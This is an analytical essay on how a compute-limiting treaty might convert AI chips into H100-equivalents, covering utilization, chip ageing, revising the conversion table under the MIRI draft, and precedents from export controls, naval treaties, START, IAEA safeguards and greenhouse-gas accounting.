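Changes to a model can also multiply the tokens from each chip, even if utilization stays the same. According to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), MiniMax's founder said the efficiency of the company's new M4 model had risen 55-fold in two months. The company had redesigned both the model and the system running it, partly to skip most of the data in some calculations. A unit based on delivered tokens would have to distinguish better use of the hardware from a model that needs less arithmetic.

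Another problem is that the owner of the chips controls most of the evidence. In its paper, Huawei tried to make its system look fast. A state under a cap would have an incentive to make its chips look slow, and it could produce a low figure without falsifying anything. In the same Huawei tests, each 910C produced 1,943 tokens per second when the system had 50 milliseconds to generate each user's next token, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. Both limits are reasonable for a real service, but using the second would reduce the chip's apparent value by 72%.

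A state could also keep its best software secret until inspectors finished testing. Independent benchmarks would make this harder, but someone would still have to choose the models, the settings and the software version.

Rated peak avoids most of these problems. It may overstate the compute of the side with weaker software, though the 910C results don't clearly show this for inference. The uncertainty is more serious for training, where there is little public evidence of utilization. For a cap on hardware that will stay in use for years, it still seems safer to count what the chips could do with good software.

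As with the choice of number format, each side's preference would depend on whether the totals serve as a ranking or a cap, so both would benefit from agreeing on the rule before they know how the totals will be used.

### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

A discount that applied only to Chinese chips would be hard to defend, because Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also run outside Nvidia's CUDA system and depend heavily on their designers' software. Epoch AI applies no software discount to any maker's chips in its world total.

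Amazon rates its Trainium2 at about 1,300 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, or 0.66 of an H100, which is close to the 0.76 for Huawei's 910C. If inspectors tested the 910C to see whether it reached its rated speed, China could reasonably ask for the same test of Trainium2.

Google's chips would make an even larger difference because they are faster. A million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If their utilization were a fifth lower than the H100's on the same work, a discount would remove 460,000 H100-equivalents, which is equal to more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If their utilization were a fifth higher, an even-handed rule would have to add the same amount.

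The result would depend on the job. Google can connect 9,216 TPU v7s in one system, but they communicate through a three-dimensional grid, so the distance between chips matters. Epoch AI points out that performance there depends more on how engineers arrange the work than it does in Nvidia's racks, where every chip can reach every other at full speed. Google's own engineers might arrange a model almost perfectly, while a customer renting the same chips might lose much of their speed.

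Delivered performance would therefore vary by owner as well as by chip model, whereas rated speed needs only one entry for each model. To keep the count fair, the parties would need one factor for TPUs run by Google and another for the same TPUs run by a customer, and they would have to revise both as the software changed. Companies would also have to reveal how well their most valuable systems run.

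### China's official exaFLOPS figures

China already publishes national totals for computing power, usually in exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or a million TFLOP/s. The reported government figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025 equals 1,590 exaFLOPS.

Chinese statistics commonly separate general computing power (from ordinary processors) and "intelligent" computing power (from AI chips). They usually give the first in FP32, a 32-bit format, and the second in FP16. A headline figure may omit these definitions, so before converting it, one has to find out which format it uses and whether it includes the speedup from sparsity. The next table divides the 1,590 exaFLOPS by the H100's speed under each reading.

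| Reading | H100 speed, TFLOP/s | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 | 23.7 million |
| Dense FP16 | 989 | 1.6 million |
| FP16 with sparsity | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| Dense 8-bit | 1,979 | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 0.4 million |

The FP32 reading is implausible because it would exceed Epoch AI's estimate for the whole world. The dense FP16 reading comes closest to ChinaTalk's count, but this doesn't prove it correct, because ChinaTalk's range is wide and the official total might cover different machines.

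Even a confirmed FP16 figure would not be enough to calculate TPP. Multiplying it by 16 gives 25.4 billion, but the true total would be higher if any of the chips score higher in a shorter format. An exact conversion requires the number of chips of each model and a rule for whether idle chips and chips rented abroad count.

Huawei's announcements show why the chip model matters. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei said customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) attributes that number to the 910C, while 董 attributes it to the 950. A thousand full 910C supernodes would contain 384,000 chips, or about 292,000 H100-equivalents. A thousand of the 1,024-chip 950 systems that Huawei exhibited in July would contain just over a million chips, or about 517,000 H100-equivalents. The 950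 attribution is unlikely to be right, because that many chips would be nearly all the 950s Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

A figure in exaFLOPS is also a poor target unless it specifies a number format. A reported but unconfirmed Chinese goal of 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030 would equal 9.9 million H100-equivalents in dense FP16, or 5 million in dense 8-bit. Meeting it with Ascend 950s would take about 19.6 million chips if officials counted the chips' assumed FP16 speed, 9.8 million if they counted FP8, and 4.9 million if they counted FP4.

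## Old chips, new chips and revising the conversion table

Companies will keep releasing chips that the conversion table does not list, whichever number format the parties choose. The mix of chips being shipped can also change within months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The combined computing power of those shipments doubled, rising more than the number of chips because more of them were faster models.

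The reference chip also becomes outdated. In the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Nvidia's V100 provided more than 90% of installed performance between 2019 and 2021, so a treaty from those years might well have used the V100 as its unit. The A100 was the most common chip by 2023, and the H100 made up more than half of the total by July 2024. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI, the B300 made up most of the computing capacity Nvidia was selling.

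Old chips stay in the total when a new generation arrives. An A100 has no FP8 mode and, at peak, uses about 80% more energy per FP16 operation than an H100. Nvidia will eventually drop it from new versions of CUDA, as it did the V100 in 2025. But a working A100 can still run older software, and it adds 0.32 H100-equivalents to its owner's stock.

Rubin is hard to convert because its advantage varies so much by format. It counts as 4.0 H100s in FP16, 8.8 by TPP and 17.7 for 4-bit work. The table needs a single number, and the best one depends on how people use the chips, which changes over time.

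### Fixed, updated and chained weights

Economic statisticians face the same problem when they measure the growth of a country's output, because they have to add up unlike goods whose relative importance changes. Two of their standard methods are the Laspeyres index, which applies the first year's weights to every year, and the Paasche index, which applies the latest year's weights.

Suppose a state owns only H100s and Rubins and uses them for two kinds of work, 16-bit training and 4-bit inference. The parties agree on how much weight each kind of work deserves, and they calculate Rubin's factor as a weighted average:

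H100-equivalents per Rubin = 4.0 × weight of training + 17.7 × weight of inference

Over two years the state buys more Rubins, and inference becomes more important.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Rubins | 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Weight of training | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Weight of inference | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| H100-equivalents per Rubin | 6.7 | 10.9 | 13.6 |

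The growth of this fleet depends on the method:

| Method | Year 0 total | Year 2 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights from year 0 (Laspeyres) | 167,000 | 502,000 | 3.0-fold |
| Updated weights from year 2 (Paasche) | 236,000 | 916,000 | 3.9-fold |
| Chained weights | 167,000 | 532,000 | 3.2-fold |

Chaining updates the weights in steps. The statistician calculates growth from year 0 to year 1 with year 0 weights (301,000 ÷ 167,000 = 1.80) and growth from year 1 to year 2 with year 1 weights (754,000 ÷ 427,000 = 1.77), then multiplies the two to get growth from year 0 to year 2.

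The worst mistake would be to compare declarations made with different tables. If the state declared 167,000 in year 0 and 916,000 in year 2, much of the apparent 5.5-fold growth in its stock would come from the new weights.

In economic statistics, updating the weights usually lowers the growth rate, because the goods whose output grows fastest tend to become cheaper and so get less weight. In this example, updating them raises the growth rate, because the weights are based on use and the state has shifted towards the work its new chips do best. Weights based on the market price of each kind of computing might lower it instead. The choice of weights can matter a great deal, since Epoch AI's measure of capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than 8-bit compute.

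Chained weights are a sensible compromise for tracking growth, but they are unsuitable for a cap because the total depends on when a state bought its chips. If a second state starts with the same fleet, buys nothing in year 1 and catches up in year 2, its chained total is about 603,000, or 13% more than the first state's, although the two now own identical chips. For a cap, it is better to apply one table to every state and recalculate earlier totals from the registers whenever the table changes.

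### Ageing, retirement and storage

A chip's rated speed does not fall as it gets older. The chip generally keeps working at that speed until it fails or its owner replaces it.

Chips fail often enough to affect a national total. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, and the faults it recorded imply that about 9% of chips would fail in a year of such heavy use. Technicians can repair some of the failed chips.

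There is little evidence on how long AI chips stay in service. Epoch AI thinks three to six years is typical. Companies' accounts are a poor guide. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five in 2025, whereas CoreWeave, a cloud company, had lengthened its assumption from five years to six in 2023. IntuitionLabs, a software company, points out that these accounting schedules are not estimates of how long an individual GPU will physically last.

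Old chips can also remain useful for demanding work. According to IFP, developers have kept using earlier generations to train the most advanced models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper chips, which date from 2022.

Many owners will retire working chips because electricity is scarce. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that performance per watt in leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year. At that rate, an operator with a fixed power supply could roughly triple its computing capacity by replacing four-year-old chips with new ones. The old chips might go to a warehouse or a buyer in another country, so they should not be removed from the count just because one data centre has retired them.

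A state might propose depreciating chips in its declaration, as accountants do with equipment. If chips lost a fifth of their original declared value each year, 100,000 A100s bought in 2021 would have a declared value of zero by the end of 2026. Yet at 50% utilization they could still reach the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 18 hours. Under the same rule, a state that bought the same amount of computing capacity every year for five years would declare only three years' worth.

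Depreciation makes more sense for outside analysts, who can't see which chips have failed. If 5% failed for good each year, about 81% would still work after four years, and an analyst could reduce an estimate based on sales by that proportion. A declaring state can count its working chips, so it doesn't need an average failure rate.

A simpler argument for leaving old chips out is that they hardly affect the total. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia's A100 sales in 2022 and 2023 come to about 896,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 2% of the world total for January 2026. An error of that size would make little difference when comparing countries.

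It would for enforcing a training limit, because at 50% utilization those A100s could together do 10^24 FLOP in about two hours. Scher and colleagues argue that, for existing chips in general, the danger comes from the absolute number that are unmonitored, however small their share of the world's stock.

### Broken chips in the MIRI draft

Article V of the draft applies this reasoning to chips that don't work at all. Broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned chips all count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. Parties may not destroy chips without oversight, and they may not salvage or resell components unless the agreement's technical body allows it.

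The reason is that someone could repair a broken chip and use it in an unmonitored facility. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that inspectors can certify their destruction, and they want authorities to watch the repair trade for chips that might end up in hidden clusters. Without the rule, a state could write off 10,000 working chips as broken and move them to a secret site. The rule removes any gain from a false report of damage, and inspectors don't have to test whether a chip is beyond repair.

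The main drawback is that the total overstates what a state can do. Suppose a state has a million H100s, 5% of them fail for good each year, and certification takes six months. About 25,000 dead chips would be in its total at any time, and under a cap they would take up room that working chips could use. Inspectors would also have to oversee the destruction of almost 140 chips a day. Under the salvage rule, technicians would need permission to use parts of one dead module to repair another.

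A register could reduce this drawback by listing chips awaiting destruction on a separate line. They would still count towards a cap, but anyone comparing two countries could leave them out. Working chips in storage could also have their own line, and inspectors might put seals on them like those used in nuclear inspections. A seal would show that nobody had used the chips so far, but the state could break it and install them within weeks, so sealed chips should still count in full towards a cap.

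### Absolute caps and shares

A cap can be a fixed number of H100-equivalents or a share of some larger total. The difference is large because the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that stock starts at 20 million H100-equivalents and keeps tripling every year:

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock | 20 million | 60 million | 180 million |
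| Absolute cap of 1 million, as a share of the world | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Cap of 5% of the world stock | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |

An absolute cap would have to cover all the large holders, because few governments would accept one that left their rivals free to grow like this. Its advantage is that it limits what a state can do, while a share cap only limits a state's position relative to others. In this example, a share cap would allow nine times as many training runs after two years.

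Share caps also make each state's compliance depend on what others do. Suppose state A has 600,000 H100-equivalents, state B has 400,000, and neither may hold more than 60% of their combined stock. If B scraps old chips that count as 100,000 H100-equivalents, A's share rises to 67%. To comply, A would have to give up 150,000 H100-equivalents or persuade B to buy more.

The MIRI draft would allow limits on yearly chip production, though it has no cap on national stocks. The production limits should leave room for replacing ageing chips and for modest growth in approved uses. "Replace" would need a definition, because swapping 100,000 A100s for the same number of Rubins would raise a state's total, measured by TPP, from about 32,000 H100-equivalents to 880,000. If the new chips had to match the total capacity of the old ones, the state could install only about 3,600 Rubins.

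Even an absolute cap does not hold capability constant, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years a million H100-equivalents could train what would have taken nine million at the start. Single inventions can also reduce the computing needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2, by the same estimate. Epoch AI likewise expects smaller, cheaper models to match today's best ones quickly.

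No hardware unit measures these gains. A treaty can account for them by lowering its limits or by trying to slow the research, and the MIRI draft provides for both. Lowering the limits soon becomes difficult in practice. If the draft's threshold for covered clusters were cut to a third each year, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to 1.8 in two years, and a single Rubin would exceed it.

A threshold tied to the largest computers would rise instead. To keep its dataset manageable, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* includes only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one at the time. In March 2025 the leading system had 200,000 Hopper-generation chips, so the threshold was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. If leading systems kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate the study found, the threshold would reach 12,500 after two years. This suits a study of the largest systems, but in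 a treaty it would exempt ever larger clusters while each chip became more useful.

### Who may revise the table

The parties could write the conversion factors into the treaty itself. States could then plan purchases with certainty, but treaties are often slow to amend. The MIRI draft calls for a review conference every three years. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, its average rate since 2022, then by each conference about 97% of it would be chips added since the previous one. Most of the total could then consist of models that nobody had built when the negotiators wrote the table.

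An annex is easier to update, particularly if the treaty sets a lighter procedure for technical changes, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. But if every change needs unanimous consent, any party can block a change that hurts it. The annex would also need a default for unlisted chips, since a new model might otherwise count as zero while the parties argued. A formula such as TPP could supply a provisional factor.

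A technical body could act even faster, but its engineers would then decide how much hardware each state may own. US officials have replaced their ratings for computers before, but those were their own rules, so they did not need a rival's consent.

The MIRI draft combines these approaches. Its text defines the H100-equivalent, and its technical body may propose changes to technical definitions. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, oversees that body, and each member can veto its decisions. Amendments to the agreement take effect once all Council members agree. Other parties can recommend amendments but have no vote, even though a new definition would apply to their chips too.

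The veto protects both powers from a hostile revision, but it could also keep a bad table in force, because whichever side gained from the old table could refuse to change it. Under a cap, the United States would have reason to block a higher factor for Rubin if it owned most of the Rubins. China could do the same with a higher factor for Ascend chips.

The head of the technical body can immediately change some limits in response to urgent security risks, including the training thresholds and the size of a covered cluster. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If the cluster threshold fell from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, a laboratory with 12 H100s in one room would have an undeclared cluster. The article that grants this power provides no transition period.

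Under a national cap, a revised table could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Suppose two states each have a limit of one million H100-equivalents, and the parties switch from FP16 speed to TPP:

| Stock | By FP16 speed | By TPP |
|---|---|---|
| State A: 400,000 H100s and 140,000 Rubins | 960,000 | 1,632,000 |
| State B: 1,263,000 Ascend 910Cs | 960,000 | 960,000 |

State A has gone from 4% below its limit to 63% above it without buying a chip. To comply, it would have to remove about 72,000 Rubins, more than half of those it owns.

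The parties could raise State A's limit by the same proportion as its total, to 1.7 million. That would keep State A compliant, but State B's limit would still be one million, and State B would object that the two had agreed on equal limits. A transition period would avoid an overnight breach, but State A would still have to give up the same chips eventually.

Another option is to apply new factors only to chips that enter the register after a certain date. No state would then break the rules because of a revision, but two identical Rubins could count differently depending on when their owners registered them. States would also have an incentive to buy as many chips as possible before the date. Under the MIRI draft, other parties would at least know about these purchases beforehand, because planned transfers of AI chips need advance notice.

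## How earlier agreements added unlike things together

The nearest precedent for revising a table of chip ratings is computer export controls, where the United States and its partners eventually replaced the unit itself. Agreements on warships, missiles, uranium and greenhouse gases also required adding unlike things together, and some of their units changed what states and companies built.

### Computers: from MTOPS to weighted teraflops

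From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Whether an exporter needed a licence depended on this score and the destination. The full method appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that ended CTP's use for whole computers.

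The exporter began with each processor's speed and adjusted it for the length of the numbers:

theoretical performance = speed × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

CTP counted a 64-bit operation in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds and a 16-bit one as half, whereas TPP gives a 16-bit operation only a quarter of the weight of a 64-bit one. A processor that could do four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation therefore had twice the CTP score when rated on its 16-bit operations.

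This became a problem when makers of ordinary PC processors added multimedia instructions, which handle several short numbers at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, these instructions made the machines appear up to twice as capable at scientific work as they were. Under the same weights, one Rubin AI chip would count as about 16 H100s, compared with 8.8 under TPP.

The next step was to combine the processors, and CTP did not simply add them. The fastest one counted in full. In a machine whose processors had separate memories, the others counted for 75% up to the 32nd, 60% up to the 64th, 45% up to the 256th and 30% after that. Links slower than 20 megabytes per second could reduce these percentages further. With fast links, a machine with 300 processors of 1,000 MTOPS each would score:

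1,000 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45 + 44 × 0.30) = 143,050 MTOPS

The discount reflected the difficulty of making many processors work together. This is reasonable for rating one machine but would have been a poor basis for a national total. The same hardware would score 227,500 MTOPS if it were divided into ten machines of 30 processors each, so a state could lower its total by joining its machines together.

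In *If You Like Pointless Exercises* (1991), Bell, then chief scientist at Stardent Computer, attacked the formula before it took effect. He objected that no machine could deliver the speed that CTP implied. He also expected buyers to replace supercomputers with boxes of smaller parts that each fell below the limit. He wanted the government to use benchmarks that manufacturers already knew, with limits that changed over time.

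The limits changed quickly. The dates and figures in the table come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress.

| Year | Licence needed above, MTOPS | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General limit |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General limit |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia |
| 1999 | 12,300 | The same |
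| February 2000 | 20,000 | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in those countries |
| 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, though the rows do not all cover the same buyers. By 2004 a typical new desktop computer scored 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had defined a high-performance computer in 1992.

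Officials set the limit mostly by what companies were about to sell, and less by what buyers could do with the machines. *Export Controls* (2000), by GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress, explains that they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. The president's report justifying the change discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to that level.

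Meanwhile, laboratories were making the substitution Bell had predicted by linking ordinary computers into clusters, which the rules did not treat as single machines. GAO found that such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. Government experts and industry representatives told its investigators that MTOPS had become an outdated and invalid measure. A group that met in 1997 had already found that delivered performance differed from the rating by a factor of two, depending on a machine's design.

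A technical advisory committee examined three replacements, and each had problems that also arise with AI chips. Counting processors would have been simpler, but nobody agreed on what a processor was. A measure based on power consumption gave different results for equally fast machines in different boxes. A benchmark would have measured real work, but the result changed with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could get around any benchmark the government chose. None would have solved the problem of clusters.

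In 2001 the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board also called for an end to MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that defenders of MTOPS thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), took effect in April 2006. Japan and the United States had proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. All the members agreed, including Russia, but China was not a member.

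APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = 64-bit speed × weight, added over all processors

The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and computers above 0.75 WT needed a licence for export to many destinations. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, have a weight of 0.9, and all others have a weight of 0.3. Officials based these weights on the share of peak speed that each kind of machine typically achieved in the work that concerned them, so APP roughly discounts for utilization.

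The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives worked examples for several machines. The table extends its cluster example to 1,024 servers.

| Machine | 64-bit peak, TFLOP/s | APP, WT |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, 1,024 vector processors | 18.4 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3, 4,096 ordinary processors | 21.3 | 6.4 |
| Ethernet cluster, 4,096 ordinary processors | 21.3 | 0.006 |

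The X1E scores more than twice as high as the XT3 despite its lower peak speed. The gap between the other two machines is much larger, although their processors are equally fast. All of the XT3's processors count toward its score because Cray designed its network specially. When servers are connected over a standard network such as Ethernet, only the fastest one counts, however many there are.

This was partly a concession. Chinese builders had already put clusters of ordinary machines on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, so US officials set the new limit to control the specialised machines that they still could. In a national declaration, the same choice would leave a large loophole.

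APP also excluded arithmetic in short number formats. Officials had corrected a fault in CTP by removing this arithmetic, but it turned out to matter most for AI. APP would therefore be a very poor measure of AI hardware. A chip that only multiplies 8-bit and 16-bit numbers scores zero, and a B300 would rank far below an H100 because it has much less 64-bit arithmetic.

### Warships: standard displacement

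In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers by weight. The text, in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), gives these limits:

| | Battleships and battlecruisers, tons | Aircraft carriers, tons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
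| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Individual ships had limits too. A new battleship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. Most smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches.

The unit was standard displacement. A ship displaces its own weight in water, so its displacement rises whenever the crew loads anything. The negotiators defined the standard condition as ready for sea, with crew, ammunition and stores on board, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Naval Gazing (2018) calls this a useful compromise, although no ship was ever in that condition.

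Leaving out fuel helped navies that had to cross oceans. Suppose an American cruiser needed 3,000 tons of fuel for the Pacific and an Italian one needed 1,500 for the Mediterranean. If fuel had counted towards a 10,000-ton limit, the American designers would have had 7,000 tons for everything else and the Italians 8,500. Under the treaty, both had 10,000. The American ship would still have been at some disadvantage because its hull had to hold larger fuel tanks.

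States soon built cruisers to the treaty's limits, and ships with 8-inch guns and a nominal 10,000 tons became so common that sailors called them treaty cruisers. The treaty also let states add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. The United States used this clause to list the carriers Lexington and Saratoga at 33,000 tons each, although they weighed about 36,000.

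The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the Ryujo to weigh less and not count toward its carrier allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed this gap by counting carriers of any size. Japan then enlarged the unfinished ship, since staying under 10,000 tons no longer exempted it.

The London treaty also limited total cruiser tonnage, with one allowance for ships with guns above 6.1 inches and another for the rest. Japan had used up the first allowance, so it built the Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns, in turrets it could later exchange for ones with 8-inch guns. It made the exchange after leaving the treaty system. It also declared the ships at 8,500 tons, well below their true weight. Naval Gazing describes them as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

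Germany also hid the size of its ships, though it was not a party to the Washington treaty. In 1934 Hitler refused to reveal the increased displacement of the Scharnhorst and the Gneisenau, according to Nuremberg trial testimony reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website. The lawyer questioning Admiral Erich Raeder pointed out that any expert would notice the extra tonnage.

Experts could do so because displacement follows from a ship's dimensions. Under the Washington treaty, states had to report each new ship's length, beam (width) and draught (depth below the waterline) as well as its weight. For a ship 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet and a hull that fills 60% of that box, the calculation is:

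700 × 100 × 30 × 0.6 ÷ 35 cubic feet of seawater per ton = 36,000 tons

A country that declared a false weight would therefore have to declare false dimensions too, and an observer could estimate some of the real dimensions from a photograph. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, so other navies could suspect a false declaration without being able to prove it.

### Missiles and bombers: what a launcher can carry

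The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear forces counted launchers. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze the number of silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of launch tubes on submarines. Baker notes that some of the early agreements depended on satellites for verification. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were on the missile inside.

SALT I counted launchers rather than warheads, which left both countries free to put several warheads on each missile and made it attractive to do so. The United States had begun to do this before the agreement and continued under it. It eventually deployed 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so 1,650 warheads counted as 550 launchers. The Soviet Union put up to ten warheads on each of its largest missiles.

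SALT II, signed in 1979, added a separate limit for launchers of missiles with multiple warheads. The negotiators adopted type rules to determine which launchers fell under it. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Around the Ukrainian towns of Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, where silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked alike, all the launchers counted toward this limit. The United States never ratified SALT II, but both countries broadly observed its limits for several years.

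START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 "attributed" warheads. Its annexes listed a number of warheads for each type of missile, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many. Inspectors could visit bases to check that no missile carried more.

Bombers had more generous rules. A bomber with only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. For bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the first 150 on the American side counted as ten warheads each but could carry up to 20 missiles. The first 180 on the Soviet side counted as eight and could carry up to 16. The table shows the effect on an imaginary American force:

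| Force | Weapons carried | Attributed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 500 missiles with 3 warheads each | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 100 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 bombers with 16 bombs each | 1,600 | 100 |
| Total | 5,100 | 2,600 |

The two sides deliberately counted bombers for less because bombers take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defences, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. The discount gave each side a reason to rely more on bombers. It made the START total a poor count of weapons, but arguably a better guide to the risk of a surprise attack, which was what worried the negotiators.

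START also let a state remove warheads from some types of missile and lower the number attributed to each missile, a practice negotiators called downloading. If a state removed more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, so that it could not quickly put them back.

New START, which was in force from 2011 to February 2026, replaced attribution with a count of the warheads on each deployed missile, though it still counted every bomber as one warhead. Counting the warheads on missiles required inspectors to look at individual missiles, with covers over the warheads to protect their design. Two governments that had inspected each other for years could accept this, but it would have been much harder to accept in 1972.

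### Uranium: the effective kilogram

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to detect whether anyone is diverting material to weapons. It needs to compare stocks that pose very different risks. A few kilograms of plutonium might be enough for a weapon, whereas a tonne of natural uranium would need much more processing first.

The agency's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from 1972, uses a special unit called the effective kilogram:

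| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 |
| Uranium, enrichment of 1% or more | Enrichment squared |
| Uranium, enrichment between 0.5% and 1% | 0.0001 |
| Uranium, enrichment of 0.5% or less, and thorium | 0.00005 |

Enrichment is the share of the isotope uranium-235, written here as a fraction. Reactor fuel might have an enrichment of 4% and weapons material 90%. The following two stocks each contain 40 kilograms of uranium-235:

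Reactor fuel: 1,000 kg × 0.04² = 1.6 effective kilograms

Weapons material: 44.4 kg × 0.90² = 36 effective kilograms

If the formula multiplied weight by enrichment only once, both stocks would count as 40. Squaring the enrichment makes the concentrated stock count 22.5 times as much as the other, which reflects that its owner has already done most of the work of separating the isotopes.

Even so, the unit does not show how many bombs a state could make. The IAEA also uses "significant quantities", the approximate amounts of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. These are 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. One significant quantity equals 8 effective kilograms for plutonium, 22.5 for uranium enriched to 90%, and only 3 for uranium enriched to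 4%.

The unit's modest purpose makes this less of a problem. The effective kilogram helps to set how much inspection a facility receives, and it does not cap a country's stock. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year. For larger facilities that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, other than reactors and sealed stores, the agreement sets a yearly maximum, which can't be lower than one and a half person-years:

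maximum inspection = 30 × √(effective kilograms) person-days

With 400 effective kilograms, the maximum is 600 person-days. With 1,600, it is 1,200, so four times as much material allows only twice as much inspection. If a weight is somewhat wrong, inspectors may spend too much or too little time at a site, but no state has to give up material because of it. States could accept a rough formula more easily for limiting inspection time than for setting an equal cap.

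### Greenhouse gases: carbon-dioxide equivalents

Climate agreements add up gases that differ both in how strongly they trap heat and in how long they stay in the air. To convert a tonne of gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, governments multiply it by the gas's global warming potential (GWP):

GWP = heat trapped by 1 kg of the gas over a period ÷ heat trapped by 1 kg of carbon dioxide over the same period

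The result depends on the period. Methane traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but mostly breaks down within a few decades, while much of the carbon dioxide remains for centuries. In its 2013 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave methane a GWP of 84 over 20 years and 28 over 100 years. The choice can reverse a ranking of two imaginary countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
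|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide, million tonnes | 100 | 130 |
| Methane, million tonnes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total over 100 years | 128 | 136 |
| Total over 20 years | 184 | 147 |

Scientists can calculate both GWPs, but physics can't determine whether warming over the next 20 years matters more than warming over the next century. Governments chose 100 years for official reporting, which generally benefits countries with many cattle or gas wells.

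Scientific estimates of the weights also change. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide throughout the first commitment period, from 2008 to 2012, although the IPCC had raised its estimate to 25 in 2007. They used 25 for the second period and use 28 for reporting under the Paris Agreement. Because their inventories list each gas separately, analysts can recalculate old totals with the new weights.

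High weights can also create perverse incentives. HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and under Kyoto's rules one tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying it, and the credits were often worth more than the refrigerant. There was evidence that some factories produced more HFC-23 than necessary so that they could destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in its emissions trading system from May 2013. The weight was scientifically reasonable, but the credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas.

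### What carries over to AI chips

START's attribution rules are the most useful model for a conversion table. Each type has one listed number, so inspectors only have to identify the type, and a state can't lower its total by claiming to use less than the hardware allows. The downloading rule would also suit chips. To have a B300 scored lower as a chip without FP4, a state would have to permanently destroy its FP4 circuits.

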